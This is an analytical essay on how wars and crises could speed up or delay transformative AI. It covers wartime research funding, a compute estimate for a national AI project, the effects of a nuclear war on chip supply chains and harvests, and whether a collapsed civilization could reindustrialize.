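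Project MAC, at MIT, received $25 million between 1963 and 1970, including $1 million for the university's AI laboratory. ARPA also supported AI at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. The field predates Sputnik, since researchers held its founding workshop in 1956 with money from the Rockefeller Foundation. But a foundation could fund a summer workshop far more easily than a decade of computers and doctoral students.

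### What research contracts did in the Second World War

These projects are famous because they succeeded, so they are a biased sample. *America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) instead covers all 2,254 contracts of the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which ran much of America's wartime research. The OSRD spent over $9 billion in 2022 prices on work including radar, penicillin and early research on the atomic bomb. At the height of the war, government-funded research produced nearly one in eight American patents, more than five times the prewar share.

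Gross and Sampat divided American invention into clusters, each consisting of one area of technology in one county, such as communications in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT. For each cluster they calculated the OSRD rate, the share of patents filed from 1941 to 1948 that OSRD had funded. They then estimated

ln(patents in year t) = β_t × ln(OSRD rate) + cluster effect + year effect + error.

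The cluster effect removes permanent differences between places and technologies, and the year effect removes changes that affected the whole country. β_t then measures how much more a cluster patented in year t if OSRD had funded a larger share of its wartime inventions.

Clusters with high and low OSRD rates grew at the same pace before 1940. Patenting in the high-rate clusters rose sharply during the war, fell back briefly afterwards, and then grew rapidly in the 1950s. A cluster with twice the OSRD rate had 20% more patents by 1960 and 30% more by 1970, relative to prewar levels. By 1970, the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40% to 50% more patents a year than clusters without OSRD patents. In Middlesex County, communications patents rose nearly thirtyfold during the war, returned to their old level, and were over ten times that level by 1965.

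The growth came as new companies started nearby and others moved in, and not mainly from the wartime inventors or direct improvements on their inventions. Later public funding helped, but the growth did not depend on it.

Gross and Sampat argue that OSRD chose projects for their immediate military value, not because the places or technologies were about to flourish anyway. For example, it preferred the atomic bomb to advanced rockets, which it saw as weapons for a later war. The matching prewar trends also support their argument. A harder problem is that the clusters affect each other. If an engineer moves from Ohio to Boston, the gap between the two widens even if the country invents nothing more. American patenting pulled ahead of foreign patenting in the technologies OSRD had funded, which suggests a national gain. But the foreign data come from Britain and France, and war damage there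 may explain part of the difference.

Because the takeoff comes after a delay, a research boom that starts new industrial clusters could bring transformative AI much closer if it is 25 years away. If it is five years away, only the work done during the crisis would come soon enough to help. That work can be very fast. In 1946 MIT claimed that five years of wartime radar development had advanced the field by 25 years, although it was assessing its own laboratory's work.

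### What war held back

Some of the technology would have come without a war, and the war interrupted two early computing projects while it paid for others. John Atanasoff and Clifford Berry had built an electronic machine for solving equations at Iowa State College by 1942. Both left for war-related jobs, and nobody finished the work. One of ENIAC's designers had seen the machine in 1941. That same year, Konrad Zuse completed a programmable computer in Berlin using telephone relays, and Allied bombs destroyed it two years later.

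The historian Matthew Hersch, by contrast, told Haddad that the digital electronic computer "would not exist" without American government support, because the few professors working on it would have run out of money and no other country could have replaced them. This is probably too strong, since banks, insurers and airlines had plenty of calculations to do and several groups had the basic idea by 1942. The planned cuts to Whirlwind still suggest that a lack of military money would have delayed computing, perhaps by many years, but no one can measure the delay.

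Telephone technology developed with much less military help. According to the National Research Council, the Cold War had little influence on American telecommunications research, most of which AT&T did for civilian purposes. AT&T installed its first commercial digital transmission system in 1962. Unlike early computer makers, it was a monopoly with income from millions of customers, so it could finance research for decades.

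Military sponsors also keep research secret. During the Second World War, the US Patent Office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 patent applications secret, and Daniel Gross found that these orders reduced and delayed later inventions that built on the secret ones. War can cut off access to foreign research too, as it did after 1914.

Two American chip programmes of the 1980s show how much openness can matter. The Pentagon spent over $900 million on the VHSIC programme, which restricted publication and required direct military relevance, but few of its chips reached military systems. DARPA (formerly ARPA) ran the VLSI programme, which did not classify its results and let university researchers send designs over a network to be made into chips within 4 to 10 weeks. Its annual budget peaked at around $93 million in the early 1980s, and its researchers developed processor designs that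 Sun Microsystems and other companies soon sold. The programmes had different aims, so secrecy explains only part of the difference in their results.

Wars can also shrink research budgets. The cost of fighting in Vietnam left the Pentagon less to spend on research, and opposition to the war turned many universities against military work. In 1969 Congress barred the Pentagon from funding research without a direct military purpose. The law was short-lived, but managers became less willing to support work that might take decades to produce useful results. By 1975 the Pentagon's funding for mathematics and computer science had fallen to its lowest level in two decades.

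### The Strategic Computing Initiative

The clearest military attempt to speed up AI began in 1983, when DARPA proposed the $600 million Strategic Computing Initiative to Congress. The Cold War had intensified, but the immediate worry was Japan, which was gaining on American chipmakers and had its own government programme for advanced computers. DARPA wanted AI programs to run a thousand times faster. It also promised three demonstrations: a vehicle that could drive itself across hostile terrain, an assistant that could respond to a fighter pilot's spoken commands, and software to help naval commanders manage battles. DARPA scheduled the breakthroughs in advance, and nearly half of the money went directly to companies.

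DARPA spent over $1 billion on the programme by 1993, before what War on the Rocks calls its collapse. Much of AI then consisted of expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. These systems needed enormous amounts of common-sense knowledge, which nobody knew how to supply. Some AI researchers later called the 1980s "years of distraction" because the demonstrations tied them to overly specific promises.

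In *Computer technology* (2003), a review of a history of the programme for Issues in Science and Technology, the policy analyst John Alic lists other problems. Managers tried at least eight ways of organising the programme, and after about 1990 the government absorbed it into another for supercomputers and networks. Its best-known product was a parallel computer from Thinking Machines, a company that sold 90% of these computers to federal agencies or military contractors before going bankrupt.

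Alic nevertheless thinks it is misleading to call the programme a failure, because it had so many goals and new military systems take 15 or 20 years to reach the field. He has a point, since the programme helped pay for Carnegie Mellon research in which a small neural network learned to steer a van in 1989. But researchers at the time lacked the data and computing power to take that method much further. Bowen notes in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown* that Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web in the same period with virtually no financial support.

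### When a crisis speeds technology up

In the cases where a crisis clearly sped up computing, the country's own industry was intact, the technology had a military use, and the state paid without expecting a commercial return. All three conditions held in the United States in the 1940s and 1950s. In Germany, bombing destroyed the computing laboratories. MIT's Whirlwind computer project nearly lost its funding before the Air Force found a use for it.

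The Strategic Computing Initiative also met all three conditions but fell short of its aims, so the technology must also be far enough along that its main problems can be solved with money. ENIAC's designers knew how a vacuum tube worked and had to make 18,000 of them run together. Nobody in 1983 had a comparable plan for machine intelligence.

Three recent cases test the conditions, if "military use" also includes other direct uses in an emergency.

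| Case | Home industry intact | Direct use in the emergency | State pays | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 vaccines | Yes | Yes | Yes | First American authorisation within 11 months |
| CHIPS Act | Partly | No | Partly | More factories, but no clear gain in chip technology |
| AI in the Ukraine war | Partly | Yes | Yes, with allies | Fast progress in drones, little in frontier AI |

The COVID-19 vaccines are the best example of a crisis speeding up a technology. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and American regulators authorised the first vaccine that December. The previous record was about four years. The pandemic disrupted some supplies, but laboratories and drug factories kept working. The American government committed about $18 billion in 2020 and ordered 100 million doses each from Pfizer and Moderna before their trials had finished, so the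 companies could start production without waiting for the results. The technology was also nearly ready. According to Haddad, DARPA had funded Moderna's work on infectious diseases years earlier, when other agencies were sceptical.

The CHIPS Act of 2022 responded to the pandemic's chip shortage and to fears about China and Taiwan. It provided $39 billion for manufacturing grants, $11 billion for chip research, and a 25% tax credit that Congress later raised to 35%. TSMC won $6.6 billion for its Arizona fabs, a small part of the $265 billion it has since promised to invest in the United States. The Act also authorised $20 billion for a new technology directorate at the National Science Foundation and $10 billion for regional technology hubs, as Gross and Sampat note, but Congress has provided much less.

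The Act meets the conditions poorly. America had strong chip designers and equipment makers, but the best manufacturing skills were in Taiwan, and no emergency forced companies to hurry. The Act has mainly moved production to safer places, which should shorten the delay after a war over Taiwan but not make AI arrive sooner in peacetime. An earlier programme suggests such subsidies can work, though slowly. From 1988 Congress gave $100 million a year to SEMATECH, a group of American chipmakers that helped their equipment suppliers catch up with Japanese rivals. By 1992 American suppliers had 53% of the world market and Japanese ones 38%, though the National Research Council says other factors contributed.

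The war in Ukraine has sped up only the AI that soldiers can use immediately. Ukrainian companies have fitted cheap drones with image-recognition software that guides them over the last few hundred metres after jamming cuts the radio link. Ukraine says it made more than two million drones in 2024, and troops can report within days whether a new version works. But the country imports its chips and has no money to spare for huge data centres. Software that recognises a tank on a small processor does little to advance general AI, so this progress has probably barely changed when transformative AI will arrive.

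### What a national AI project could add

The nearest modern equivalent of ENIAC or Apollo would be a government project to build the most powerful AI system possible. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimated for Epoch AI how large a training run such a project could carry out by the end of 2027. They assumed the project would have enough political support and focused on chips and electricity.

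At its peak, the Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of American output, which would be $122 billion a year today. NASA's budget peaked at around 0.8%, or $244 billion. Berg and Ho used the larger figure for three years and assumed that 80% of it would pay for hardware. An H100 chip provides about 2.2 × 10^10 operations per second for each dollar, and they expected this to improve by 30% a year. The total computing power is then

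0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10^10 = 1.7 × 10^22 operations per second.

Running these chips for 100 days at 40% of their maximum speed, and doubling the result because less precise arithmetic is faster, gives 1.2 × 10^29 operations. A second method assumes the government takes over most of the AI chips that American companies would have bought anyway, equivalent to 27 million H100s. It gives about 3 × 10^29. Berg and Ho settled on 2 × 10^29, about 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4 and roughly two years ahead of the trend. For comparison, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* found that the data-centre sites companies were discussing for 2030 could support runs of 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 operations.

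Electricity did not look like the main obstacle. The project would need 7.4 gigawatts, and companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired generation in 2027. The government could also use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to give the project priority for equipment.

Private spending has since overtaken the project Berg and Ho imagined. The four largest technology companies expect to invest $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, three times the project's yearly cost. AI investment makes up about 3.6% of American output, more than four times Apollo's share at its peak. Not all of that money buys chips, and some of it goes abroad. But if the world's AI computing power was equivalent to 15 million H100s in early 2026 and kept growing 3.3-fold a year, it would have reached about 40 million by the end of the year. With three-quarters of that, the United States would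 already have more than the 27 million H100s in the estimate for late 2027. That share comes from an incomplete dataset, so the comparison is rough.

The government could still gain something by bringing together chips that rival companies now use separately. Berg and Ho estimate that this alone would multiply the compute of the largest project by four or five. Training compute for leading models grows about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI, so pooling is worth about one year of growth in compute. It is worth less in overall progress, because algorithms improve at the same time. If compute and algorithms together improve 15-fold a year, as in the estimate for Taiwan, multiplying compute by k saves

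log k / log 15 years.

| Change | Increase in compute | Lead in training compute | Lead in AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC makes only AI chips | up to 1.5x | 0.3 years | 0.2 years |
| Twice as many AI chips | 2x | 0.4 years | 0.3 years |
| One project uses all American AI chips | 4–5x | 0.9–1 year | 0.5–0.6 years |
| Ten times as many AI chips | 10x | 1.4 years | 0.9 years |
| The two-year lead estimated in 2025 | 25x | 2 years | 1.2 years |

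The top row assumes that all of TSMC's high-performance computing revenue, 68% of its total, comes from AI, and that TSMC could switch the rest of its production to AI chips. It couldn't switch all of it, because much of its equipment is for older processes. Making ten times as many chips would require roughly ten times the current investment, or more than a third of American output. Spending on that scale is possible in principle, since the United States spent nearly 40% of its output on the military at the height of the Second World War. But there are not enough fabs to make the chips, and new ones take three to five years to build.

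Even the estimated gain from pooling may be too high. Berg and Ho note that developers need to run a series of smaller experiments before a very large training run, and more chips do not always shorten the series. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and needed more people than expected, perhaps for this reason. Merging rival laboratories would also take months, and some researchers would leave. A single secret project might then concentrate on one approach, with fewer outsiders to notice its mistakes. If transformative AI were only a year away, the merger could use up most of the time that pooling saved.

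A war over Taiwan would give the government its strongest reason to start such a project, but would also cut off most of its new chips. Berg and Ho mention this problem but do not include it in their estimate. If the loss of Taiwan stopped compute growth for three years, it would delay AI by about 1.8 years at normal rates of algorithmic progress. Pooling the remaining American chips could shorten the delay by about six months, to roughly 1.3 years.

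## What a large nuclear war would leave of AI development

A nuclear war between India and Pakistan would probably delay transformative AI by less than five years, because neither country makes advanced chips or has many of the largest AI data centres. A full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia would destroy much of the AI industry directly, and the delay could range from a few years to more than a century. Much of that uncertainty exists because scientists disagree about how much soot burning cities would send into the upper atmosphere.

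### Cities and industry

Researchers often model the regional war as an exchange of 100 bombs of 15 kilotons, about the size of the one dropped on Hiroshima. In the best-known projection of famine after nuclear war, published in *Nature Food* in 2022, a team led from Rutgers University estimates that these bombs would kill 27 million people directly. The war would destroy few of the machines used for AI, but the loss of skilled workers would be greater because India has about a fifth of the world's chip designers, many of them in Bengaluru.

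In the Rutgers-led team's full-exchange scenario, 4,400 weapons of 100 kilotons hit targets in the United States, Russia, China, Japan, Germany, France and Britain, killing 360 million people directly. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress requested, uses 2,000 warheads for its largest scenario, assuming that each country would keep half its weapons in reserve.

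Either attack could destroy most of the leading AI laboratories, which are in or near large cities. The biggest data-centre hubs are in Virginia, Beijing and London, according to *Global Nuclear Effects* (Stoutland, Jaworek and Williams, 2025). Some of the newest AI sites are far from any big city, but that may not protect them. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, is close to Dyess Air Force Base, where the United States plans to station nuclear bombers.

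### Electricity and electronics

An undamaged data centre cannot run without power. A 1979 study for the US Congress found that ten missiles could destroy about two-thirds of American oil refining capacity. In 1987, researchers at MIT modelled an attack on the country's energy industry with 240 warheads, equivalent to under 1% of the American arsenal at the time. In their model, fuel shortages stopped transport and then other industries, causing most of the population to starve, and the survivors lived in "near-medieval" conditions for decades.

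A nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere can also damage electronics without harming anyone on the ground. Its gamma rays knock electrons out of air molecules, and the Earth's magnetic field makes them spiral and give off a brief, intense radio pulse called an electromagnetic pulse (EMP). A slower effect then drives currents through long power lines, much as a solar storm does. The pulse reaches everything within line of sight, a radius of about 2,200 km for an explosion 400 km up. An explosion at that height over Nebraska would cover most of the United States, but one over Delhi would not reach Taiwan.

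Experts disagree about how much damage an electromagnetic pulse (EMP) would do. In 2008 a congressional commission concluded that an EMP could bring the American economy to a near-total standstill. The Electric Power Research Institute, which works for the power industry, found in 2019 that a single explosion would probably cause a regional blackout, not a national one. Many AI chips might survive inside metal racks, but their owners would also need working cooling systems and network equipment to use them.

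### Trade and finance

The war would harm countries far from the fighting by disrupting trade. *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War*, a paper Nick Ritchie of the University of York wrote for the Nuclear Threat Initiative in October 2026, argues that even a "limited" exchange could set off a chain of failures. Modern systems for food, water, energy and finance depend heavily on each other and have little spare capacity. Food prices could soar, power and water systems could fail, and governments could be overwhelmed when people most needed them.

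Ritchie's argument is plausible, but nobody knows how far the failures would spread. Stoutland and colleagues found little modelling of what would happen to countries that were not attacked. The 2026 war in Iran is some evidence against the most pessimistic view, since chipmakers kept operating by outbidding other industries for helium. But insurers and lenders could price the risk in that war. After a nuclear attack, they might refuse to cover ships or finance data centres anywhere until they knew whether more attacks would follow.

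A war between India and Pakistan would probably slow AI development mainly by reducing investment. If spending on AI chips halved for three years, as in a severe financial crash, the delay would be six months to two years. A war that destroyed American cities would remove the customers for those chips as well as the lenders, because four American companies account for most of the world's investment in AI.

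### How soot destroys harvests

Cities contain a great deal of wood, plastic, fuel and asphalt. If enough of it burns at once, the separate fires can merge into a firestorm, which draws in air from all sides and drives a column of smoke upwards. Soot, or black carbon, in the smoke absorbs sunlight and heats the air around it, and the warm air carries the soot higher. Soot that reaches the stratosphere spreads around the world and, like volcanic sulphate, can stay there for years.

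The soot cuts harvests much as a large volcanic eruption does, by blocking sunlight, shortening summers and weakening the monsoons. The Rutgers-led team calculated that temperatures over farmland would fall by up to 1.5°C with 5 million tonnes of soot and up to 14.8°C with 150 million tonnes. Harvests would fall by 7% in the first case and around 90% in the second, three to four years after the war.

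| Soot in the stratosphere | Weapons on cities | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million tonnes | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 million tonnes | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 million tonnes | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 million tonnes | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
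| 47 million tonnes | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 million tonnes | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The first five rows are wars between India and Pakistan, although 500 weapons is more than the two countries are thought to have. The last row is the full exchange.

The number of deaths from hunger depends heavily on what people do. The team assumes that all international food trade stops, and that people eat all stored food in the first year and half of the grain now fed to animals. Even with normal harvests, ending trade would leave about 5% of the world's people, some 350 million, without enough food. That is more than in the 5-million-tonne case, so the first row mostly reflects the end of trade. If people shared food equally around the world, wasted none and ate all the grain now fed to animals, there would be enough for everyone even with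 47 million tonnes of soot. The team leaves out hardier crops and greenhouses, which would help, and shortages of fuel and fertiliser, which would make the famine worse.

### The dispute over the soot

Mills and colleagues (2014), in *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict*, modelled 100 bombs of 15 kilotons and assumed the fires would produce about 5 million tonnes of soot. They found that the soot would rise into the stratosphere and that 37% of it would remain there after 8.7 years. Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory modelled the same war in 2018 and found much smaller climate effects. According to *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020), the two groups differ over the source of the soot and the kind of fire.

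Reisner's team at Los Alamos and its critics largely agree about how the climate would respond to soot high in the atmosphere. When the team put 5 million tonnes of soot there in its own model, the cooling was similar to earlier results. But when it also simulated the fire, little of the soot rose that high. Critics objected that the team had modelled an American suburb, which has less to burn than a dense South Asian city, and had ended the fire simulation too early to show sunlight lifting the smoke over several days. The team later simulated a fire with much more fuel and did get a firestorm.

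A third study suggests that each group may be right about its own kind of city. *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* simulated individual smoke plumes and fed the results into a global climate model. According to ZME Science, the world would cool by 1 to 1.5°C if dense city centres burned, but by little or nothing if only suburbs did. Smoke can also rise further when sunlight heats it. This happened after large forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020, when smoke rose high into the stratosphere and stayed there for months. But those fires put at most 20,000 tonnes of soot there, and it is unclear how much soot from burning cities would get high enough to start rising in this way.

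The uncertainty is at least as great for a full exchange. In one simulation, the climate cooled by nearly 10°C after two or three years, with 58% less rain and snow, but Reisner told Eos that a nuclear exchange's effect on the climate was still unresolved. Newer work often reuses the old soot figures. For example, *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates skin cancer deaths after the ozone layer thins, using the same cases of 5 and 150 million tonnes of soot. If those figures are too high, the cancer estimates probably are too.

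The National Academies committee did not settle the dispute. It ran no models and linked no scenario to an outcome. It concluded that scientists understand the climate fairly well, but know much less about how modern cities burn, what the fires would emit and how people would respond. It also judged that plausible wars today involve far fewer warheads than the wars scientists studied in the 1980s. It asked for several groups to run the same scenarios through different models, and its members urged researchers to focus less on extreme cases, as Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* reported.

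If soot is proportional to the number of warheads, the committee's 2,000 would produce about 68 million tonnes instead of 150 million, which is still more than in any of the regional cases. But the committee wants scenarios to include targets outside cities, and an attack mainly on missile silos and remote bases would burn much less.

### Which countries could feed themselves

The next table gives the Rutgers-led team's estimates of how much food each country would have in the second year after the war, compared with 2010.

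| Country | 5 million tonnes | 47 million tonnes | 150 million tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | +71% | −79% | −99% |
| China | −2% | −82% | −99.6% |
| Russia | +25% | −89% | −99% |
| France | +59% | +11% | −99% |
| India | −1% | −18% | −65% |

In the mildest case, the United States would have more food than before because it would stop exporting grain and feed less of it to animals, so hunger at home would not threaten American AI companies. Countries that make chips would be more exposed. Japan grows only about 38% of the calories its people eat and Taiwan about 30%, so both would depend on imports. They are rich enough to outbid most other countries for food, but that would not help if exporters banned sales altogether.

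With 150 million tonnes of soot, most countries could feed less than a quarter of their people. Australia is the main exception, because it grows a lot of wheat and would stay warm enough for it. New Zealand would also suffer less than most. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson compared island countries as refuges from a nuclear winter and ranked Australia and New Zealand near the top. Both countries might have to take in many refugees. New Zealand would also run short of fuel and lose many digital services, according to a study cited by Stoutland and colleagues.

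### What would remain for AI

Almost everything needed to build AI would survive a regional nuclear war. How much would survive a full exchange depends on which countries escaped attack and whether they could feed themselves.

| Input | Main places | Threat in a full exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Logic chips | Taiwan | Hunger, lack of fuel, loss of foreign suppliers |
| Memory chips | South Korea | The same, and possible attack because American forces are there |
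| Chipmaking chemicals and wafers | Japan | Direct attack |
| EUV machines | Netherlands | Attack on nearby bases, loss of German and American parts |
| Data centres | United States, China | Direct attack, loss of electricity |
| Researchers | United States, China, Britain | Direct attack |

ASML shows how hard it would be to spare the chip industry. Its headquarters are about 35 km from Volkel, an air base that is widely believed to store American nuclear bombs. Even if its factory survived, ASML would still need mirrors from Germany for its EUV machines, and light sources that it makes in San Diego, which also has one of the largest American naval bases.

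Only about 10% of the computing power in large AI clusters is outside the United States and China, and some of that is in Britain, France, Germany and Japan. Suppose 5% of the world's AI chips survived with electricity, equivalent to about 2 million H100s at the end of 2026. The world's stock would fall to its level of about two and a half years earlier. The surviving chips could still repeat GPT-4's training in about seven hours if they were all in one place. Surviving people would probably also have capable models, because people all over the world have downloaded freely available ones.

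The southern hemisphere would be the safest place for researchers, but few work there. No leading AI laboratory has its main research base there, and there is no leading-edge chip fab. Universities in Australia, Brazil and South Africa could preserve knowledge of AI and train students, but they could not continue frontier research for long because nobody could replace their chips.

### How fast bombed countries recovered

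In the Second World War, American bombers destroyed almost half of the buildings in 66 Japanese cities. The economists Donald Davis and David Weinstein (2002), in *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points*, used this to test whether cities recover from enormous shocks. They compared each city's growth after the war with its loss during it:

growth from 1947 to 1960 = b × change from 1940 to 1947 + other influences.

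A b of 0 would mean that the bombed cities stayed smaller for good, and a b of −1 that they made up the whole loss. The estimate was close to −1. Most cities regained their earlier size relative to other Japanese cities within about 15 years, and even Hiroshima and Nagasaki eventually returned to their earlier growth trends. In later work, the two economists found that cities also tended to recover the same industries.

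This is encouraging evidence that chipmaking could return to places like Hsinchu after a war. But it is about the size of cities relative to each other, so it doesn't show how quickly Japan as a whole recovered. Japanese output per person regained its wartime peak only in the mid-1950s. West German industrial production was about a third of its 1936 level in 1946 and passed that level around 1950.

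Both countries had help that might not exist after a full nuclear exchange. The United States, whose industry was intact, sent food to prevent famine and gave each country well over a billion dollars in aid. It also sold them machines and technology. In 1953, for example, the company that became Sony agreed to license the transistor from an American manufacturer. West Germany also had more industrial equipment at the end of the war than in 1936, because factories had expanded faster than bombs destroyed them. India and Pakistan could get similar help after a regional war, but a full exchange would leave the countries best able to help in ruins, and might destroy ASML too.

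Cold War estimates of how long the American economy would take to recover from a nuclear war vary widely. In 1973 the economists Dresch and Baum calculated that output would return to 80% of its prewar level within nine years of a 500-megaton attack. A 1987 review of the research concluded that recovery would take a few years. The Cato Institute thought 40 or 50 years more reasonable, if recovery was possible at all. Most of the optimistic studies assumed that courts, money and property rights would keep working. They also considered an economy that relied on steel and oil and did not yet need chips from a dozen countries.

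### How long AI would be delayed

All the delays in this table are inference. No published study estimates them.

| War | What happens | Delay to transformative AI |
|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan | Little soot, and trade recovers within a year or two | 0–1 years |
| India and Pakistan | Poor harvests and export bans, which also disrupt East Asian fabs | 1–5 years |
| United States and Russia | Little soot, and most of East Asia escapes attack | 3–15 years |
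| United States and Russia | Attacks or famine wreck the chipmaking countries, but industry survives somewhere | 15–50 years |
| United States and Russia | Severe nuclear winter ends industrial production worldwide | Over 50 years, perhaps centuries |

The first row assumes a fall in investment and the loss of some Indian engineers. In the second, a three-year halt in new chips would cause a delay of about 1.8 years, and a depression could add as much as two more years. In the fourth row, survivors would first have to restore food and power, which might take most of a decade because the soot would linger. They would then have to rebuild an industry far more complicated than any Japan or West Germany had to restore. The last row depends on whether a collapsed civilization could industrialize again.

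The third row depends most on what happens to China. If China stayed out of the war and its harvests didn't fail, it would keep its laboratories and about 15% of the world's AI computing power. Having only that much computing power would by itself delay AI by about eight months, and Chinese laboratories were only months behind American ones in 2025. The rest of the delay would come from a worldwide depression and the loss of American and European chip technology. If Russia or the United States attacked China too, as the Rutgers-led team assumes, a delay of under ten years would be very unlikely.

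## Whether a collapsed civilization could industrialize again

Some people would very probably survive a worldwide collapse of industry, and their descendants would probably industrialize again. Published estimates of how long that would take range from about 100 to 33,000 years. Survivors would inherit far more metal and written knowledge than anyone had in 1700. They would have less coal that is easy to mine, though probably enough if the collapse came in the next few decades. It is much harder to say whether they would keep the skills and institutions that industry needs.

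### Who would survive

Luisa Rodriguez may have spent more time on this question than anyone else, according to 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*. In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause human extinction?* (2020), she considers three catastrophes and counts civilization as collapsed if nearly all the world's industrial farming, water, power, transport and government stop working for more than six months.

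| Immediate deaths | People left | Other damage | Long-term survivors | Extinction within a generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | Millions to hundreds of millions | "Exceedingly unlikely" |
| 90% | 800 million | Ruined infrastructure, nuclear winter | Hundreds of thousands to hundreds of millions | "Very unlikely" |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Worse infrastructure damage and nuclear winter, perhaps biological weapons | Tens to hundreds of thousands | "Fairly unlikely" |

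She doubts that the first catastrophe would make civilization collapse everywhere, since four billion people could probably keep essential systems running in some places. Others, including Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a guide to rebuilding technology called *The Knowledge*, think civilization could collapse at that death toll or a lower one.

Survivors would at first live on food from shops and warehouses. Rodriguez estimates that billions of survivors would use up these supplies within a year. She expects violent competition to reduce their number to hundreds of millions or fewer. The remaining food might support them for up to a decade or more, and they could learn to farm and fish during this time, which Dartnell calls a "grace period". Rodriguez's calculation is very rough. It assumes that people eat the food before it spoils, and it leaves out livestock.

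Many well-equipped European explorers starved where local people lived comfortably, because the explorers didn't know how to find food there. But between one and two billion people today are subsistence farmers, and Rodriguez expects more than 50 million of them to have the skills, land and supplies to carry on after a collapse. Other survivors would have knives, lighters and survival manuals.

Her strongest argument is that if survivors live in n separate groups, each with a chance p of dying out, the chance that all of them die out is p^n. With eight million survivors in 800 groups, each with a 99% chance of dying out, the chance of extinction is only 0.03%. With 80 groups it is 45%, but it is hard to believe that a group of 100,000 would have a 99% chance of dying out.

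Rodriguez acknowledges that the formula assumes the groups' fates are independent. If a disease or a change in the climate had a 5% chance of killing every group, extinction would be at least 5% likely however many groups there were. The margin is also thin in her third case. She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors, and she expects later disasters to leave perhaps tens of thousands of the original 800,000.

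### What survivors would inherit

| Requirement | In 1700 | After a collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Population | About 600 million worldwide | Perhaps tens of thousands to hundreds of millions |
| Farming | Wheat yields of about a tonne per hectare in England | Better crops, but little fertiliser |
| Metals | Under 30,000 tonnes of new iron a year in Britain | Roughly 30 billion tonnes of steel in buildings, vehicles and machines |
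| Energy | Untouched coalfields, wood, wind and water | Less shallow coal, but also dams and generators |
| Knowledge | No germ theory or electric power | Books about both, but few experts |
| Institutions | Courts, banks and worldwide trade | Memories and written laws |

Population would recover fairly quickly by historical standards. Ten million people would become 600 million in about 400 years at 1% annual growth, but would take about 4,000 years at 0.1%. Knowledge of disease makes the faster rate plausible. About 43% of children died before age five in the early nineteenth century, according to MacAskill's *End Notes* to *What We Owe The Future*. Clean water, latrines, soap, and a mixture of sugar, salt and water for diarrhoea would prevent many such deaths, and none of these requires industry.

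Modern crops would be of limited help without fertiliser. At Rothamsted, an English research station, scientists have grown wheat on the same field since 1843. The unfertilised plots still produce only about a tonne per hectare, even with modern varieties, while plots with manure produce several times as much. Survivors would therefore need animals, crop rotation and a source of phosphorus, the hardest nutrient to replace. Crushed bones would supply enough phosphorus at small scale. Survivors would also need older seed varieties, because many commercial crops are hybrids whose seeds do not reliably grow into plants with the same traits. With all this, one farmworker might feed five other people, which would free most of the population for other work.

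Metal would be the survivors' greatest advantage. If ten million people survived, each would have about 3,000 tonnes of steel. Thin sheets would rust away within decades, but rails, beams and engine blocks would last much longer. Melting scrap is also easier than smelting ore. Some salvaged parts would save generations of work. A lathe needs an accurate screw to cut other accurate screws, and engineers took 200 to 300 years to make the first precise metal ones. Survivors could take one from an abandoned workshop.

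### Coal, wood and falling water

Dartnell (2015), in *Could we reboot a modern civilisation without fossil fuels?*, concluded that a second industrial revolution would be very difficult without coal and oil. People have already used the most accessible oil, and Slashdot's *Can Civilization Reboot Without Fossil Fuels?* argues that extracting the rest would require the advanced machinery that survivors would be trying to rebuild. Dartnell also doubts that anyone could have tested and improved the first steam engines without readily mined coal. Those engines turned less than 1% of their fuel's energy into useful work, so they were worth running mainly at coal mines, where fuel cost almost nothing.

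William MacAskill, the philosopher who wrote *What We Owe the Future*, agrees that the easy oil has gone. But according to *Reasons Not to Burn Coal That Have Nothing to Do with Climate*, he argues that survivors could still dig some coal without geologists or advanced equipment. He fears that people will burn this coal too, and has proposed buying a coal mine to keep its coal in the ground. *Should we buy coal mines?* examines this idea at length. The dispute is therefore mostly about how much shallow coal is left.

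Britain mined a little over 2 billion tonnes of coal between 1700 and 1850, which gives a sense of how much an industrial revolution needs. Its annual output rose from about 3 million tonnes to 60 million over that period. The US Energy Information Administration estimates that American companies could still recover about 230 billion tonnes, around 40% of it from surface mines. The surface-mineable coal alone is roughly 40 times what Britain used to industrialize.

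Modern surface mines, however, use enormous machines to strip away tens of metres of rock, which people with shovels could do only in the shallowest places. Even so, survivors would need only one tonne in 40 of this coal to match Britain's total, and about three quarters of the world's reserves are outside America.

The Latrobe Valley in south-eastern Australia may have the most useful coal deposit. Its brown coal seams can be 100 metres thick or more, often under only 10 to 20 metres of soil and clay, and companies first mined them in the 1880s. Brown coal is wet, gives about a third as much heat per tonne as British coal, and is poor for making iron, but it would still fuel steam engines. Australia is also one of the countries most likely to feed itself after a nuclear war.

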